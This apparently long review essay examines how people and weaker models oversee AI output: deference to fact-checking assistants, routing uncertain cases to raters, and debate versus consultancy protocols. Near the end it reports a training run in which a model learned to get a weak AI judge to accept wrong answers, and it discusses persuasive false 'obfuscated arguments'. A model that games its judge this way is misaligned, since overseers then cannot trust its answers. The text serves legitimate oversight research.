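To measure undervaluation, researchers usually ask people how likely guilt is before and after they hear the forensic evidence. In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) call the odds after the evidence divided by the odds before it the "effective likelihood ratio". If a juror's estimate rises from 10% to 50%, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:1, so she has treated the evidence as having a likelihood ratio of 9. If the true likelihood ratio was 1,000, she undervalued the evidence.

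To judge whether jurors undervalue forensic evidence, researchers need to know how much weight it deserves. Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson (2013), in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, point out that early studies compared jurors with a calculation that assumed error-free laboratories. Jurors who suspected mistakes would have seemed too cautious even if they were reasoning well. Several later studies included laboratory error and still found undervaluation, but their design made it hard for participants to overvalue the evidence. For example, if the correct answer is 99.9% on a scale from 0 to 100, an answer can be far too low but at most 0.1 points too high.

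Thompson and his colleagues ran their own experiments with students and members of a county jury pool. On average, people gave DNA evidence about the right weight. Their verdicts and estimates of guilt varied appropriately with the chance that the laboratory had falsely reported a match, which contradicts the experiments in which people ignored that chance. But people overvalued the DNA evidence when a false report was much more likely than a coincidental match. The juror in the opening example makes this mistake by focusing on the one-in-a-million chance of a coincidence and neglecting the one-in-a-thousand chance of a false report.

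In *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) test more directly whether suspicion explains why jurors appear to undervalue forensic evidence. They gave 541 people a sexual assault case with either DNA or shoeprint evidence and asked them to estimate the chances of a coincidental match, a laboratory error and a frame-up. About half rated the defendant's guilt on a scale where each step changed the odds roughly tenfold. A likelihood ratio of a million should move a juror six steps if a coincidental match is the only risk. When an expert described the evidence as this strong, people moved only 2.1 steps on average, as if the ratio were about 130.

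That caution was consistent with the participants' own estimates of what could go wrong with DNA evidence, but they gave shoeprint evidence less weight than their own estimates justified. So jurors do undervalue some forensic evidence, particularly from less familiar methods, but some apparent undervaluation is reasonable doubt about laboratories. People may be similarly slow to trust a new kind of AI assistant, even if it has excellent test results.

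### From a track record to a single piece of advice

Telling people how accurate examiners are can help them decide which examiners to trust, but not which of a single examiner's matches are wrong. A rater who always works with the same AI assistant faces this second problem. If she learns that the assistant is right 90% of the time, she may become more or less willing to accept its advice, but she has no new reason to accept one verdict and reject another, because the figure applies equally to all of them.

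A more detailed record of the assistant's accuracy can help the rater make better decisions. Suppose the assistant judges 1,000 sentences and gets 900 right. It is right on 98% of the 800 ordinary sentences but only 58% of the 200 that involve calculations. The rater, working alone, would judge 75% of the calculations correctly. If she knows only the assistant's overall accuracy, her best policy is to accept all its verdicts and score 90%. If she knows its accuracy on each type of sentence, she can accept its verdicts on the ordinary sentences and judge the calculations herself. Together they get 784 + 150 = 934 right, or 93.4%.

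A confidence score on each answer can also give the rater information about the case in front of her. But either kind of detail requires more testing than a single overall figure. If a developer tests the assistant on 100 calculations and finds no mistakes, its error rate on calculations could still be as high as 3%.

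## How people checking AI output respond to AI help

A developer who has a confidence score for each of an assistant's verdicts can show the scores to raters or use them to decide which cases raters see. Jain and colleagues tried both in their fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, and using the scores to select cases worked better.

Their 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. It judged each sentence repeatedly, and its confidence was the share of those attempts that agreed with its final verdict.

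### Sending people only the uncertain cases

First, 475 online workers rated the sentences without help. Each sentence got between five and six ratings on average, and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant. But as the assistant's confidence dropped, its accuracy fell faster than the raters'. On the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority.

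The researchers therefore used the human verdicts on these 280 sentences and kept the assistant's verdicts on the other 1,638. The assistant was right on about 1,513 of the 1,638. The raters were right on about 200 of the 280, and the assistant would have been right on about 169 of them. The combined verdicts were right on about 1,713 of 1,918 sentences, or 89.3%.

Routing does not correct the assistant's confident mistakes. About 125 of its roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences that no rater would see under this arrangement, so even flawless raters would have brought the combined accuracy to only 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should, although a range of other cut-offs also did better than the assistant alone.

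### Nine ways of showing the assistant's work

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the assistant could help people with the 280 uncertain sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. They divided online workers into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone. One saw the assistant's web searches and their results, and another also saw the quotations it had chosen as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of its reasoning, verdict and confidence, and the last saw two opposing analyses, a simple form of debate. The researchers warned every assisted group that the information could be misleading.

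| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Only the search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the assistant had judged the sentence correctly and did no harm when it hadn't. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong, raters were slightly less accurate than chance. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because similar people did much better on the same sentences without help.

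Raters over-relied on the assistant when they saw its verdict with its reasoning or with only a confidence score. When they saw the verdict alone, or the reasoning without a verdict, their accuracy on the assistant's mistakes was lower than that of unassisted raters, but not significantly so. The confidence score evidently didn't put raters on their guard, although all of these were low-confidence cases and the display described even 65% as "low".

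The quotations were probably safer partly because the assistant could find the right passage and then misread it. A rater who sees only the passage has to draw her own conclusion, and may draw the correct one without having to find the flaw in a finished argument. Search results without selected quotations made no difference to accuracy. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored them, but raters took longest when shown these results, so perhaps they read them and found little they could use.

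The quotations mainly made raters better at telling the assistant's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones, while the fuller display, with the reasoning and verdict, mainly made them agree with the assistant more. In this signal detection analysis, a rater counts as accepting the assistant's verdict whenever her own matches it, whether or not she saw it. Discrimination (d′) was about 0.85 for raters working alone, 1.18 with the quotations, and 0.95 with the reasoning and verdict. Bias towards acceptance (c, where lower values mean more acceptance) went from −0.14 for raters working alone to −0.23 with the quotations and −0.60 with the reasoning and verdict.

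The evidence that quotations help raters (p = 0.023) is much weaker than the evidence that reasoning and verdicts hurt them when the assistant is wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers compared each of nine displays against no help. If none of the displays had any effect, there would be nearly a one in five chance of at least one difference as large as the one for quotations.

### Practice and pay

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations, to test how much the quotations could add to the combined system. The majority verdict was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, from 89.3% with unassisted raters. The assistant alone scored 87.7%.

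Some of those two extra points probably came from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later wave, the researchers ran assisted and unassisted groups at the same time, with raters who had more fact-checking experience. Individual raters working alone judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. The combined system reached 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the quotations, so the quotations no longer made a detectable difference.

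The fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A more skilled rater can gain less from the assistant's correct verdicts and lose more from its wrong ones. Across all 1,918 sentences, assisted raters still did better than unassisted ones, because the assistant was usually right. A developer who tested the display on a typical mixture of cases would see accuracy rise and could easily miss the drop on the cases where people had most to contribute.

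Paying people for accuracy should reduce deference that comes from saving effort, but some over-reliance seems to come from being persuaded, which a bonus doesn't prevent. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were right. With the bonus, unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the assistant had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus. They weren't hurrying, since every form of assistance made people slower.

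### Twenty minutes of research per question

Perhaps these raters needed more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each, over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4 and gave a second estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave a third estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and it was in fact right on 75% of the questions.

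Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For example, when an item asked for the better translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, the guidance suggested looking up the two Lojban verbs that distinguished the options.

People with this guidance got 73% of the questions right and people without it got 74%, which was not a significant difference. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer from GPT-4. If everyone spent the suggested 20 minutes, the research took nearly 1,700 hours in total.

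The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One, who couldn't work out the answer to a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

For any one person, this reasoning can be sound. Suppose a participant thinks that GPT-4's answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that she will find a contradiction when she researches 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If she finds no contradiction, her confidence should rise to about 80%. If she finds one, it should fall to 33%. Over many wrong answers, her average confidence should drop from 75% to about 66%.

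The participants' average rose instead. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. It's also possible that the participants weighed the information fairly but it was misleading. The experiment included only 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and GPT-4 may have got them wrong because the easily found sources support the wrong answers.

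Participants did move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so the research was of some use. But the guidance weakened this difference, because people who had it moved less far towards right answers than people who didn't, and just as far towards wrong ones. This was partly because the guidance was poor. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. A model that has misunderstood a question is poorly placed to identify where it might be wrong, and better guidance from another source might have worked.

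### Questioning the chatbot

Earlier research was more encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better on two tasks than either the model alone or people without its help. One task used exam questions from many subjects, and the other used questions about long stories that participants did not have time to read in full.

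In the transcripts, Recchia and colleagues found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before answering an exam question correctly and 5.6 before answering one incorrectly. Participants did best when they sent none. This would be surprising if people were exposing the model's mistakes by cross-examining it, so Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

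The transcripts are weak evidence for this explanation. People probably ask more when a question is hard, and they would get hard questions wrong more often even if they questioned the model skilfully. The explanation also fits only the exam questions. On the stories, the number of messages made no difference, and participants could not have known the answers beforehand.

Recchia and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that made the strategy nearly useless. They gave 192 online workers four questions each, from the same specialised fields as the larger study. Before getting any help, the participants were right only 55% of the time. They then chatted with GPT-3.5, using cross-examination tips from Bowman and colleagues' study. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. The researchers had recorded the model's own answers beforehand, and it was wrong on exactly one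 of each participant's four questions.

After chatting with the model, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly less often than the model (75%). They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, and a few others were slips or lucky guesses. In 40, participants had drawn contradictions out of the model, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or both. Questioning the model can work, then, but it did so in about a fifth of the cases where it was needed, and participants would have had less to find if the model had contradicted itself less.

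### Too little weight on a confident AI

Agarwal and colleagues seem to have found the opposite problem. In the first stage of their experiment, in July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements taken from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of which were true. For each statement, participants saw a probability that it was true. The researchers derived this probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o and adjusted it to match how often such statements were true. Participants could also search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct verdict.

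Participants were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as the AI (73.3%). They did better than the AI when it was unsure, and were right 62% of the time when it gave a statement a 50% chance of being true. But they did worse when it was confident, and would have done better to follow it when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%.

Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was evenly balanced between true and false, yet they still overrode the AI too often. The researchers attribute the excessive overriding to overconfidence, which is evident in the participants' own estimates. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

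The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the participants' distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. In an earlier study of professional radiologists, some of the same researchers blamed distrust instead. The researchers hypothesize that experts know their own abilities but discount outside advice, while amateurs misjudge their own abilities but accept advice more readily.

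In the second stage, with 2,000 new participants, the researchers compared several ways of dividing the work:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without help | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

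As in the later wave of the DeepMind study, nearly all the benefit came from routing. Showing people the AI's view of the uncertain cases added almost nothing, since a probability like 55% gives them little information.

### Rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice

People can accept an AI's mistakes and also override it when it is right, because the share of right advice they accept (fR) and the share of wrong advice they accept (fW) are separate numbers. Participants in the chatbot experiment did both. Their overall score of 71% and the 72 errors they caught imply that they accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones. They rejected about 100 right answers, more than the number of errors they caught, so they were less accurate than the model.

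Agarwal and colleagues' finding leaves room for the same combination. When the AI gave a statement an 81% chance of being true, participants were right about 79% of the time. Many pairs of fR and fW would produce that score. If participants accepted 90% of the right predictions and 68% of the wrong ones, for example, then

0.81 × 0.90 + 0.19 × 0.32 ≈ 0.79

In 1,000 such statements, they would reject 81 correct predictions and catch 61 wrong ones. Following the AI every time would be more accurate, so by the economists' standard they would under-respond to it. They would still let through 129 of its 190 errors.

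Reduced effort can make both faults worse. A rater who stops looking for evidence but still overrates her first impression may override the AI about as often as before. But her overrides will be split more evenly between right and wrong predictions, so fR drops and fW rises. The effect in this experiment was modest. On statements the AI labeled false with high confidence, participants' own information became about 2.7 percentage points less accurate when they could see its prediction. On other statements, the loss was negligible.

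Which fault dominates probably depends on what the person knows and what the AI shows her. Agarwal and colleagues' participants judged ordinary factual claims that they could look up, and the AI gave them only a number. They usually had some impression of their own, which they could be overconfident about. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew almost nothing about surgery or Lojban and read a fluent explanation. The DeepMind raters fell in between, and how far they deferred depended on whether they saw an argument with a verdict attached. These experiments differ in many other ways, so comparing them suggests this explanation but doesn't test it.

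### What changes as the AI improves

Reviews of the wider literature find the same shortfall. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published the review of 106 experiments that Recchia and colleagues cite, which mostly covered older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in those experiments, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

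Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse the experiments. The new review drew on 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone.

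Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which is consistent with the success of routing. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is compatible with the harm explanations did in the DeepMind study, because explanations that make people agree with the AI more often will raise accuracy wherever the AI is usually right. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these patterns come from comparing different experiments and do not establish causes.

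As AI systems improve, people will lower the AI's performance on more tasks. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen in their experiment if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. With web access, Sol judged 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. If people saw its probabilities and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of labour would reach 86.7% accuracy and send 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o.

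These figures assume that people would treat Sol's probabilities as participants treated GPT-4o's in 2024. The researchers did not test this assumption with a new experiment. When they examined 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes, they found that 12 involved statements whose official labels were wrong or ambiguous. So when a person overrides an AI this accurate and matches the label, an experimenter can no longer be sure that the person has caught an error.

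## Does a second, opposing assistant prevent deference?

A rater who can't find the flaw in an AI's answer may still recognise it when somebody points it out. Debate relies on this by having a second AI attack the first one's case, so the judge only has to decide whether the attack succeeds. Research on expert witnesses gives reason for caution, because opposing experts often made mock jurors doubt both sound and flawed research.

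### Who argues, and who chooses the side

In the usual form of debate, a question has two possible answers and the experimenter assigns one to each AI. Each AI writes an opening argument, reads the other's, and replies, typically for three rounds. The judge, either a person or a weaker AI standing in for one, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Some versions also let the judge ask questions.

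Consultancy has only one AI, the consultant, which argues for a single answer over several rounds while the judge questions it. The experimenter usually assigns that answer, which is correct half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway.

Open consultancy is closer to how people normally use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy, and nobody has told the model which side to take. Fabien Roger, who proposed open consultancy in 2024, also wanted developers to train the consultant to be as convincing as possible, to set a demanding standard for other methods to beat. Researchers have mostly skipped that training.

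| Procedure | Who argues | Who chooses the answers | Score for always accepting the first AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One AI | The experimenter, who makes it right half the time | 50% |
| Open consultancy | One AI | The AI | The AI's own accuracy |
| Debate | Two AIs | The experimenter, who assigns opposite sides | 50% |
| Open debate | Two AIs | The first AI chooses and the second must oppose it | The first AI's own accuracy |
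| Proposer-critic debate | Two AIs | The first AI answers and the second may agree or object | The first AI's own accuracy |

### What pure deference would score

The last column matters because it sets the score that a judge has to beat. When the consultant is right half the time, the formula for team accuracy becomes

0.5·fR + 0.5·(1 − fW) = 0.5 + (fR − fW)/2

When a consultant is assigned the right answer half the time, a judge who always accepts its answer scores 50%, and even a slight ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is enough to do better. Always accepting is much harder to improve on when the consultant picks its own answer. In Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the consultant chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task.

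Two experiments with human judges show how much difference a second, opposing assistant makes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 after questioning a consultant that was right about half the time. The paper's counts imply that they accepted its answer in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. In Recchia and colleagues' smaller experiment, the people who questioned a chatbot accepted its answers at almost the same rates, about 82% and 63%.

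Rahman and colleagues' judges were right 60% of the time, whereas always deferring would have scored 50%. Recchia and colleagues' chatbot was right on three questions out of four, so always deferring would have scored 75%, but participants were right 71% of the time. People deferred about equally in the two experiments, yet the first group seems to have resisted a misleading adviser, while the second seems to have lost accuracy by overriding a good one.

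Assigned consultancy is still useful. It produces as many wrong answers as right ones, so researchers can see how judges handle mistakes without running a huge experiment. It also simulates a worst case in which human feedback has completely failed to steer a model towards the truth. But if a method beats assigned consultancy, we learn only that the method protects people from an adviser who is wrong half the time. Judges using it may still do worse than if they simply believed a good model.

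### Human judges of AI debates

In two 2022 experiments with human debaters and judges, short debates did not significantly help the judges. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when skilled people argued, and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with AI debaters. In both studies, the debaters could read the story the questions were about and the judge could not, so a debater could help simply by quoting a passage. Kenton and colleagues then used AI judges on questions with no hidden text. Debate still beat assigned consultancy, but was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone.

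Rahman and colleagues tested judges on a subject about which people already had firm opinions, rather than on a story hidden from them. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which could cite scientific sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy moved it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

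Firm opinions gave judges surprisingly little protection against a lone consultant. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, and in about half the judge gave up the right answer. Judges with mainstream views did so 60% of the time, and sceptics 39%.

Debate mostly prevented deference. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debate sessions, and their final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate. For the sceptics, the advantage was about five points and not statistically significant. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage for debate of 4% to 10%.

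Carro, Mester and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 507 people (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). They wrote pairs of statements about ten unfamiliar technologies. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. Participants picked a statement, either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and then picked again. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the technology, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

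| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same technology (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Only the second row shows a statistically significant change. The two rows are also hard to compare because the groups started at different levels of accuracy. The debate group started well below 50%, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but chance could easily produce a gap that size between groups this small.

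Looking at who changed their minds avoids part of this problem. The percentages in the paper correspond to the following numbers of people:

| | Began wrong, switched to right | Began right, switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |

If the debate group had started at 51% and switched at these rates, it would have finished at about 63%. So the unequal start probably doesn't explain debate's advantage, and may even make it look smaller than it is.

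In the table, a single consultant corrected mistaken people about as often as a debate did, but it misled people who were already right four times as often. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern. A second, opposing assistant seems to help mainly by giving people a reason to keep a correct answer when the other assistant argues against it. This will help less on questions so difficult that few people start with a correct answer, which are the ones where developers most need scalable oversight.

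Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate. After debates, though, more confident judgments were more often right. In a larger pool of people who had read a debate, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of 85 or more.

### Votes, discussion and dissent

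A developer who can afford several raters can have them vote. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated what each group would have decided. The majority would have been right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy for human judges in the study.

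Most of that 20-point rise came from the debates rather than the voting, since individuals who had read a debate were already right about 61% of the time. If three people are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, a majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.61 this gives 66%, slightly above the groups' actual accuracy. People who read the same debate may make the same mistake, and voting then does little to correct it. If a misleading debate leaves each reader only 40% likely to be right, the majority is right 35% of the time.

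In another part of the experiment, small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Salerno and colleagues' mock juries, by contrast, distinguished the stronger expert from the weaker one only when they deliberated. The chat-room discussions may have been too short, or the participants may have had nothing to add to what the debaters had written.

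More worryingly, when AI judges deliberated with copies of themselves, an outnumbered judge was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of one model to start from opposing beliefs and then discuss a debate. In panels of three, a copy that was the only one with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a copy that was the only one with a wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed.

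People also respond to how many AIs agree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to predict things like a stranger's income, with advice from one, three or five simple AI models that were each right 70% of the time. Three advisers led to more accurate predictions than one, but five were no better than three. When the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter weakened the pressure to conform, but widespread disagreement confused people and made them worse at deciding which advice to follow.

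These advisers disagreed because they had reached different conclusions. In an ordinary debate, one AI disagrees because the experimenter has told it to, so the fact that it objects is no evidence that the other side is wrong, and only the content of its objection can help.

### Checking a critique or treating it as testimony

A judge can use a criticism in two ways. Suppose one AI writes a computer program and another objects that it fails when the input is zero. The judge can trace what the program does with zero, or she can decide which AI to believe. In the second case she is treating the criticism as testimony and, like Brewer's juror, choosing between experts she cannot assess.

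The difference can determine whether a critic is worth having. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A critic that may agree or disagree objects to 70 of the 100 wrong answers and, by mistake, to 90 of the right ones. A judge who believes every objection rejects the 70 wrong answers but accepts only 810 of the right ones, so 880 of her verdicts are correct. If she had ignored the critic and accepted every answer, 900 would have been correct.

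If she instead checks each objection and judges 80% of them correctly, she rejects 56 of the wrong answers and only 18 of the right ones, giving 938 correct verdicts. She has to examine only 160 answers closely, but she still misses the 30 errors that the critic did not flag, so she depends on the critic even when she checks every objection.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a critic of this kind on programming and logic problems. All the judges were AI models. In each of five pairings, a stronger model proposed and criticised answers and a weaker one judged them. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, judged the work of Opus 4.6. The study compared this with open consultancy, in which an AI argues to the judge for an answer the AI has chosen.

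The critic raised the judge's score in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights performance on right and wrong answers equally. Judges there approved fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before, so they became better at telling the two apart.

Unlike the others, the successful pairings had a critic that was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checked what the critic wrote. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict, looking for signs that it had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, they found such signs in at least 91% of these transcripts when a critic was present.

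In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge checked 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% with one. In the other, checking fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. So adding a critic can make a judge less careful, because summarising a disagreement is easier than solving the problem. Both conditions failed in both pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit. In 94–99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate. This helps developers, since a single critique is easier to produce and quicker to read than three rounds of argument. But the result may not hold for human judges, who might need a rebuttal to see that an objection is mistaken.

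People may also find it harder to check a critique than these models did. A rater who can't read code can only treat a programming critique as testimony, so she may be swayed by how well each side argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which changes in presentation unrelated to the evidence moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

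The two AIs could also settle their disagreement themselves. In Jiang, Chen and colleagues' *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models that disagree look for the exact point in dispute and may change their positions. On difficult expert questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate.

But the method seems to work largely by making deference more accurate. Jiang and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer the two models agree on, and that both models honestly seek the truth. If the models usually reach agreement, the result depends mainly on their ability and very little on the judge's. When both settle on the same wrong answer, the judge hears no objection to it.

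Debate may also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to make the judge accept wrong answers, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic trained alongside it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near that peak. The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques, because critics without a limit soon won almost every debate by writing more.

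### Has anything beaten open consultancy with human judges?

Rahman and colleagues, like Carro and colleagues, used human judges but assigned their consultants a side, while Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy but had no human judges. The closest thing to a comparison of debate and open consultancy with human judges is Recchia and colleagues' chatbot experiment. Half of its participants read arguments for both answers beforehand, which was in effect a one-round debate, while the other half had something close to open consultancy.

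People who only questioned the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model itself (75%). Those who first read both arguments were right 73% of the time, but their advantage over the first group was not significant in the planned statistical test.

In an unplanned analysis, however, people who had read both arguments did significantly better on the questions the model had got wrong, and there was no sign that they did worse on those it had got right. If this result holds up, a short debate would help people catch more errors with little loss of accuracy when the model is right. But even with both arguments, people did no better overall than they would have by accepting every answer from the model.

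The debate-style display in the DeepMind fact-checking study did not significantly raise raters' accuracy either. No experiment published since appears to have found that human judges do better overall with debate, or with any other such protocol, than with open consultancy.

AI judges have had more success with debate, though not consistently. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, which is rubber-stamping in the strict sense. In open debate, they caught many more of the assistant's errors but also rejected more of its right answers. On questions with no hidden text, the strongest judge's overall accuracy was about the same with debate and consultancy, and weaker judges did worse with debate. A developer who mainly wants to catch errors might still prefer debate, and might keep a rater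 who slightly lowers a team's accuracy for the same reason.

A test with people would need about 1,100 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%. Recchia and colleagues had 384 per group, and only 96 of those were on questions the model had got wrong. Judgments of that kind are harder to collect with better models, which make fewer errors for judges to catch.

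Another difficulty is obfuscated arguments, which are false but persuasive, and so hard to evaluate that an honest opponent may be unable to show the judge where they go wrong. Irving, one of debate's inventors, has written that the experiments since the original proposal were too underpowered to detect this problem. He hopes to see more experiments with human participants, and new sets of questions designed to provoke such arguments.

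## Which interventions improve scrutiny and which only increase distrust

Instead of adding an opposing assistant, a developer could make raters answer before they see advice, warn them, train them, or hold them responsible for mistakes. Any of these might lower the share of wrong advice that raters accept (fW), but so would anything that made them distrust the assistant. An intervention improves scrutiny only if it lowers acceptance of wrong advice by more than it lowers acceptance of right advice. Raees and Papangelis use a similar standard from earlier research, which defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

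An intervention can pass this test and still make the final verdicts less accurate. If the assistant is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, accuracy rises only if the rate at which adjudicators accept wrong advice falls more than nine times as much as the rate at which they accept right advice.

The number of overrides is a poor measure of scrutiny. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those. It was right in 75% of all trials, so random overrides would have been mistaken only slightly more often.

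### Answering before seeing the advice

Psychologists call devices that interrupt a hasty decision "cognitive forcing functions". According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they began in medicine and aviation, with checklists and required pauses.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 online workers. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The ordinary displays showed its suggestion and explanation at once. With the forcing designs, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice, depending on the design.

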